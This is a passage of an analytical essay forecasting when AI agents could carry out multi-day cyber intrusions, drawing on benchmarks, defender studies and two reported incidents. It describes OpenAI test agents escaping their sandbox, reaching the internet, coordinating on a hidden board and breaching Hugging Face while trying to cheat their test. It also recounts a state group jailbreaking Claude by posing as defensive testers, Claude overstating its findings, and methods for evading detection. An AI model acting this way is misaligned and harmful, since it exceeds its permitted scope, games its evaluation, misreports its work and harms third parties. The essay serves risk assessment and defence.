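Operational security also gets harder with scale, which is otherwise one of an agent's main advantages. Suppose every operation carries a 1% chance of a mistake that identifies the attacker. A team that runs five operations has a 5% chance of making at least one such mistake, while someone who runs 100 with copies of an agent has a 63% chance. The copies may also use the same tools and behave similarly, so a defender who can recognise one could recognise the others.

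An attacker who uses a closed model has to hide from its developer as well as from the victim. NCC Group, a security company, counts this need for caution as an advantage for defenders, who can more easily use the most capable models. The attacker can switch to an open-weight model, but those were four to seven months behind in AISI's July comparison. For attackers who switch, the forecast date is later by at least that lag.

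AI could make some intrusions harder to trace to the groups behind them. Investigators identify hacking groups partly by their characteristic techniques. Balassone and colleagues gave their agents public profiles of five state-linked groups to imitate. In the successful company runs, 55 to 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the imitated group's profile. The researchers argue that this undermines identification by technique.

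The match may be less impressive than it sounds, because hacking groups share many techniques and any intruder would partly fit any group's profile. Investigators also have other evidence, such as payments for servers, which could lead them to an agent's operator even if the agent imitated another group perfectly.

### Harder throughout, or held back by one skill

Stealth, response and operational security could change the forecast in two ways. In the simpler case, real operations are harder than benchmark tasks by the same factor k at every length. A 40-hour intrusion is then as hard for an agent as a benchmark task of 40 × k hours, and the forecast date is later by D × log₂ k, where D is again the doubling time. At 4.7 months per doubling, a factor of 10 delays the date by 15.6 months. The central range for an 80% horizon of 40 hours would shift from early 2027–early 2028 to mid-2028–mid-2029.

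A factor of three would delay the forecast date by only about seven months. In the company exercise, the attacker took about three times as long against the stronger defender, but that was a single run, and the attacker also compromised fewer machines. This is too little evidence to set a value of k.

Older evidence from software fits the simpler case. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for "messiness", using features such as whether the environment changes while the agent works and whether the agent can make irreversible mistakes. Models did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. In the formula, k was above 1 and roughly constant. However, few if any of those tasks had an opponent trying to stop the model, and far stronger models have since replaced those tested.

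If an intrusion requires a skill that improves more slowly than the rest, that skill determines when AI agents could carry out the intrusion. Once the other skills are good enough, improving them further does not bring that date forward.

Results from Irregular look more like this case. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose to 100% on short network and vulnerability tasks, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once. The two it never solved must be evasion tasks, because it never failed a network or vulnerability task.

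Adding evasion to the earlier chain calculation also brings it closer to GPT-6 Astra's results on whole scenarios. Suppose a scenario is a chain of six tasks, half about networks and half about vulnerabilities, plus one evasion task. The short-task scores then predict success rates of 26% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra, close to the actual 27% and 59%. The fit is only suggestive, because the chain's length was chosen to fit these two results and Irregular does not say how much its scenarios depend on evasion. If weak evasion limits GPT-6 Astra, a successor could not do much better on such scenarios without better evasion.

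Extrapolating the evasion trend would be a mistake, because a gain of one percentage point in a little under five months, on so few tasks, can't establish a rate of progress. At that rate, 80% success would be about a decade away, but skills can improve suddenly. Over the same period, models went from never solving Zero Energy to solving it every time.

There are still reasons to expect evasion to lag. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the agency, counts avoiding detection among an attacker's technical problems. It gives poorer feedback than most technical problems do. An agent usually learns at once whether an exploit worked, but an intruder who still has access can't tell whether the defenders have missed the intrusion or are watching it. NCC Group adds that people share defensive information but not the most advanced attack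 tools, which leaves models less to learn from.

An attacker or a developer can test privately whether a security product raises an alarm. This makes part of evasion an easily checked task, the kind on which models improve fastest. Such testing helps less against a human analyst who notices something odd.

### Unguarded targets and human partners

The objection matters less for victims who barely monitor their networks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but none that exploited a new kind of weakness. The agency worries that AI leaves less margin for error to organisations that neglect the basics. An organisation that has left familiar weaknesses open probably doesn't have anyone checking its alerts overnight. The number of such organisations is uncertain, but an attacker could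 find targets even if they are a minority.

Attackers can also choose whom to attack and when. Suppose an agent would complete 80% of its attacks on undefended networks and has a 45% chance of avoiding detection on defended ones. If these probabilities are independent and every detected attack fails, the agent succeeds against defended networks 36% of the time. That rate is high enough for a criminal who can attack many companies, but too low for a spy who needs access to one particular network.

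Many criminals can also accept being detected by the victim. Ransomware attackers only need to stay hidden until they have done the damage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that criminals often work from countries that protect them from retribution. Even being identified may have few consequences for them.

Tests without defenders also leave out human help, which biases the forecast the other way, toward a later date. In the chain of six tasks plus one evasion task, a person who handled the evasion with 90% success would raise GPT-6 Astra's overall rate from 52% to 90%. States already have people who can do this and, according to Lohn, deniable networks from which to launch attacks. Such an operation would not be autonomous, and the supply of skilled people would limit how many an attacker could run at once. But the victim would be no better off,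 since an agent could still have done most of the 40 hours of work.

The earlier dates are therefore more relevant to ordinary crime than the objection implies. For intrusions against a bank or a defence ministry with a good security team, a forecaster should apply a large k or wait for evidence that evasion is improving.

### Whether defenders gain as much from AI

These replies assume that defences stay as they are, but defenders can use AI too. Suppose they make intrusions harder over time, so that k doubles every M months. An agent's horizon on defended networks then doubles every

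1 / (1/D − 1/M)

months. With a D of 4.7 months and a k that doubles every year, the result is 7.7 months. An agent that starts from AISI's 14-hour horizon of mid-2026 and a k of 10 would reach 40 hours of defended work in mid-2029, about 15 months later than if k had stayed at 10. If k doubled every 4.7 months or faster, the agent would never reach it.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defence to keep pace because both sides draw on the same models. They cite an earlier study of attack-and-defence contests between agents, which found no statistically significant difference between the two roles. Defence can also be cheap. In their 30-machine test, a single Opus 4.6 agent covered the whole network for an hour at a cost of $1.31. NCC Group points out that AI helps both sides find vulnerabilities, but that defenders then fix them. AISI found and fixed vulnerabilities this way in its cloud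 exercise, for less than £1,000 in tokens.

Even with the same model, defenders can't use it as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) gives Chismon's reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while a defender often can't tell whether an action worked. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

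The experiments with AI defenders support this argument. One defender locked itself out, and others protected a network by making it unusable. Requiring a person to approve each defensive action avoids such accidents, but it slows a company's response while agents are making attacks shorter.

Human attention limits the search for vulnerabilities too. When AISI had a model review its source code, the model produced more "high" and "critical" reports than the other methods, but many were exaggerated or not exploitable in practice. The most experienced engineers spent so long sorting the reports that this method, the easiest to start, became the most labour-intensive.

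The wider literature on offence and defence doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and found that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. One of the defenders' advantages is that attacks take time, and faster agents directly reduce that time. Two of the attackers' advantages are that defence has to be reliable and involves more bureaucracy, and better models don't obviously change either.

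For a forecast that runs to 2028 or 2029, how quickly organisations adopt automated defence probably matters more than how well it could eventually work. In September 2026, Chismon judged that nobody could yet rely on defensive agents, and that making their actions safe enough was an unsolved problem. For most organisations, k therefore seems unlikely to double every few months in the next year or two. Those with large security teams and early access to the best models could do considerably better.

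## Intrusions that AI agents have carried out

In a real intrusion, people are using the network and the defenders don't know an attack is coming. Simulated networks reproduce these conditions poorly, so real incidents are a useful check on the forecast, even though nobody has timed an expert on the same operations. Two incidents have first-hand accounts detailed enough to separate what the agents did from what people did.

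### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into organisations. The group targeted about 30, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only a "handful" of successful intrusions.

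People chose the targets and persuaded Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. The group's own software then split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude, which explored the networks, found weaknesses and sorted stolen data by its value. Claude needed a person's approval to exploit the weaknesses and, later, to use stolen credentials. People also decided what data to take. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that a person directed the final download too.

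Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the volume and speed of requests, so the figure measures Claude's share of the activity and is only weak evidence of its share of the difficult work. The other 10 to 20% included the decisions that each operation depended on.

Anthropic also gives times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the results. In both cases, the person's time was about 3 to 6% of Claude's. At that rate, one operator could supervise roughly 20 to 30 agents at once, provided they didn't all need a decision at the same time.

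Anthropic does not say how long any single intrusion lasted, but Claude kept track of operations across sessions spanning several days. Much of the information needed to continue was stored outside the model. The group's software recorded the state of each attack, and Claude wrote notes that the operators could use to resume after an interruption, so no single run had to last for days.

Claude often overstated its results. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

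The campaign ended because Anthropic detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. Anthropic does not mention any victim that noticed first. Some of the intrusions may have continued, since the group appears to have handed its access to other teams, who could have carried on without Claude.

Lyptus's recent trend, extended backwards, puts the best models' 50% horizon at about 1.7 hours in September 2025 and does not reach 40 hours until November 2027. A state group was therefore running multi-day operations, with a model doing most of the work, about two years before that date.

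### What a supervisor adds

A calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a 40-hour operation has ten four-hour stages, and an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours. The agent has a 50% chance of completing each stage, so it would complete all ten about once in a thousand tries. Now suppose a person checks each stage and has the agent try again if it failed. The table gives the horizon an unsupervised agent would need for the same chance of success, calculated from Ord's constant-failure-rate curve.

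| Attempts allowed per stage | Chance of completing all ten stages | Horizon an unsupervised agent would need | Months of progress this is worth, at 4.7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4 hours | – |
| 3 | 26% | 21 hours | 11 |
| 5 | 73% | 87 hours | 21 |

With up to five attempts per stage, the person would review about 19 results. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take a little over three hours of human work for a 40-hour operation.

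The table probably overstates the benefit of retrying, because it treats the attempts as independent and leaves out the risk of alerting defenders. But besides ordering another attempt, a skilled supervisor can suggest a different approach or do the step themselves.

An agent that reliably recognised its own failures could also retry without a supervisor. Claude did not reliably recognise its failures in the 2025 campaign, which made the human checks more valuable. Supervision should become less useful as models get better at checking their own work.

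A group with skilled operators only needs an agent that can work alone for the longest stretch between two human decisions, and the group can shorten that stretch by supervising more closely. Such a group could therefore use agents to do harm earlier than the forecast date for an agent working 40 hours alone. The forecast is more relevant to attackers who have no skilled people, or who want to run more operations than their people can supervise.

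### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, reported on 16 July 2026 that autonomous agents had carried out an intrusion into its systems from start to finish (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company did not know who had launched the agents or which model they used. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

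OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found ways onto the internet and used an internal software store to post messages to each other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been stuck on tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and were looking for a way to cheat. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the test was scored. No person told them to attack the company, and their reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

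| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up the message board |
| 9 | First attacker action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online |
| 11 (Saturday) | Agents run their first commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers, and many agents stop running |
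| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 | OpenAI connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The operation lasted about four and a half days. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over 108 hours. The agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for roughly two and a half of those days, according to an extract in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI reports that once the agents could run commands on one server, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

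Nobody knows how long this would have taken an expert. If the agents were three times as fast as a person at the steps that had to be done in order, those 13 hours would represent up to 39 hours of expert work, almost exactly the forecast's target. But the factor of three is a guess, and the agents may have spent some of the 13 hours waiting or doing work that led nowhere.

The intrusion also doesn't show that any one agent had a multi-day horizon. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the recovered actions failed. With hundreds of agents at work, one success was enough, because the agent that found it could share it on the board. When the agent that started the work ran low on tokens, it used the board to pass its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger token budget. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached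 some of the group's results alone, mostly those from its wider effort to cheat the test.

Both operations lasted longer than any single run because a shared record preserved their progress. People supervised that record in the 2025 incident, while the agents maintained it themselves in the 2026 one.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion ended

A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. The agents spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and the company cut off their access on Monday. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a signal went unanswered that weekend.

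The attack was already fading by then. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but think an outside process killed them. If the agents had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced a much larger attack on the Monday.

OpenAI was slower to notice the intrusion. On 27 June, its on-call staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 17 July, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its connection to the intrusion three days later, when it found that credentials its agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face.

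Hugging Face also used AI to investigate the attack. Safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests to process the attack logs because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The intrusion was easier for these agents than it would be for an outside attacker. OpenAI supplied the computing power, and the agents had budgets large enough to run for days. The model that did most of the work was not publicly available and had reduced safeguards. An outside attacker might still be able to afford a similar intrusion. If each of the 700 agents had cost $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the total would have been about $118,000.

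Other conditions made the intrusion harder, since the agents first had to break out of OpenAI's test environment and no one had given them a plan. They also failed at their goal. Many already had the answers to their tasks and were trying to get past a check on how they had found them, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to this kind of test. The incident is strong evidence that agents can gain and extend access for days without human direction, but weaker evidence that they can complete an operation whose goal an attacker has chosen.

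The developer's runaway test also bears on the NCSC's May 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027. That judgement was not clearly wrong, because the NCSC had not ruled such attacks out and was assessing attackers rather than developers' tests. But after July 2026 a forecaster should no longer assume that such an attack needs skilled people throughout.

### How attackers ordinarily use AI

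Both incidents were exceptional. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on how much AI had enabled the harm. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, which probably favours the more active ones. The scores rely partly on Anthropic's own classifiers, so I put more weight on what the accounts used Claude for.

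Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. About 84% used it for evasion, but often to hide malware from security software, which is different from staying unnoticed in a live network.

The espionage group used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, no more than several of the low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues think the group stood out because its scaffold let Claude link the techniques together and act on the results. In their live-network study, Lin and colleagues also found that a better scaffold mattered far more on a network than on puzzles. Scaffolds are software, so other attackers can copy them much faster than they can train skilled staff.

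That may be what happened in the autumn of 2026. In late September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a marked rise in attacks since September. Attackers had combined agent frameworks built for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. According to Martin, one such framework was reportedly used in an October breach of the European Commission.

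The NCSC found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by people without AI tools, but not novel, since the agents used tools that ordinary attackers already had. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks left a foothold for further activity by agents or people.

Little of this activity requires agents with a long time horizon, because most of it repeats short tasks on many systems, and a person can take over once an agent gets in. The rise is evidence that attackers are adopting agents quickly, but it would look much the same whether the best available agents had a time horizon of two hours or forty.

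### Why incidents give no success rate

An incident shows that a capability existed by a certain date. The July 2026 incident means that the first multi-day intrusion without human direction happened no later than that month. But a 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, so forecasters also need data on failed attempts to estimate it.

Suppose attackers launch 100 operations with agents that succeed half the time, or 5,000 with agents that succeed 1% of the time. Either way, they get into 50 networks. If investigators recognise an agent's work in one in ten of these intrusions, the public record shows five incidents in both cases, although the agents' abilities are very different.

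The 2025 campaign comes closest to providing a success rate. If a "handful" means three to five, the group got into 10 to 17% of its targets. That figure is for Claude and its operators together, against organisations the operators had picked, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent working alone would succeed. There is no rough count of attempts for the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI says only that its agents also made various unsuccessful ones.

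Successful operations can be missing from the record too. Sophos (2026) warns that AI assistance often leaves no visible trace in security data. It identified such assistance in one case only because the attackers had left their development tools on a device it could examine. The warning is plausible because a command looks the same whether a person or a model issued it.

The missing cases also make it hard to tell how many agents are stealthy. The NCSC says that current agent frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, which is probably true of most of them, given how many systems they try. But a quiet agent would be less likely to appear in the NCSC's reports, so those reports can't establish that quiet agents are rare.

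Developers can best fill this gap, because they can see failed operations on their own models as well as successful ones. For each account it bans, Anthropic could publish how many live targets the account attacked, how many it broke into, and how often a person intervened. Those figures would still leave out attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.
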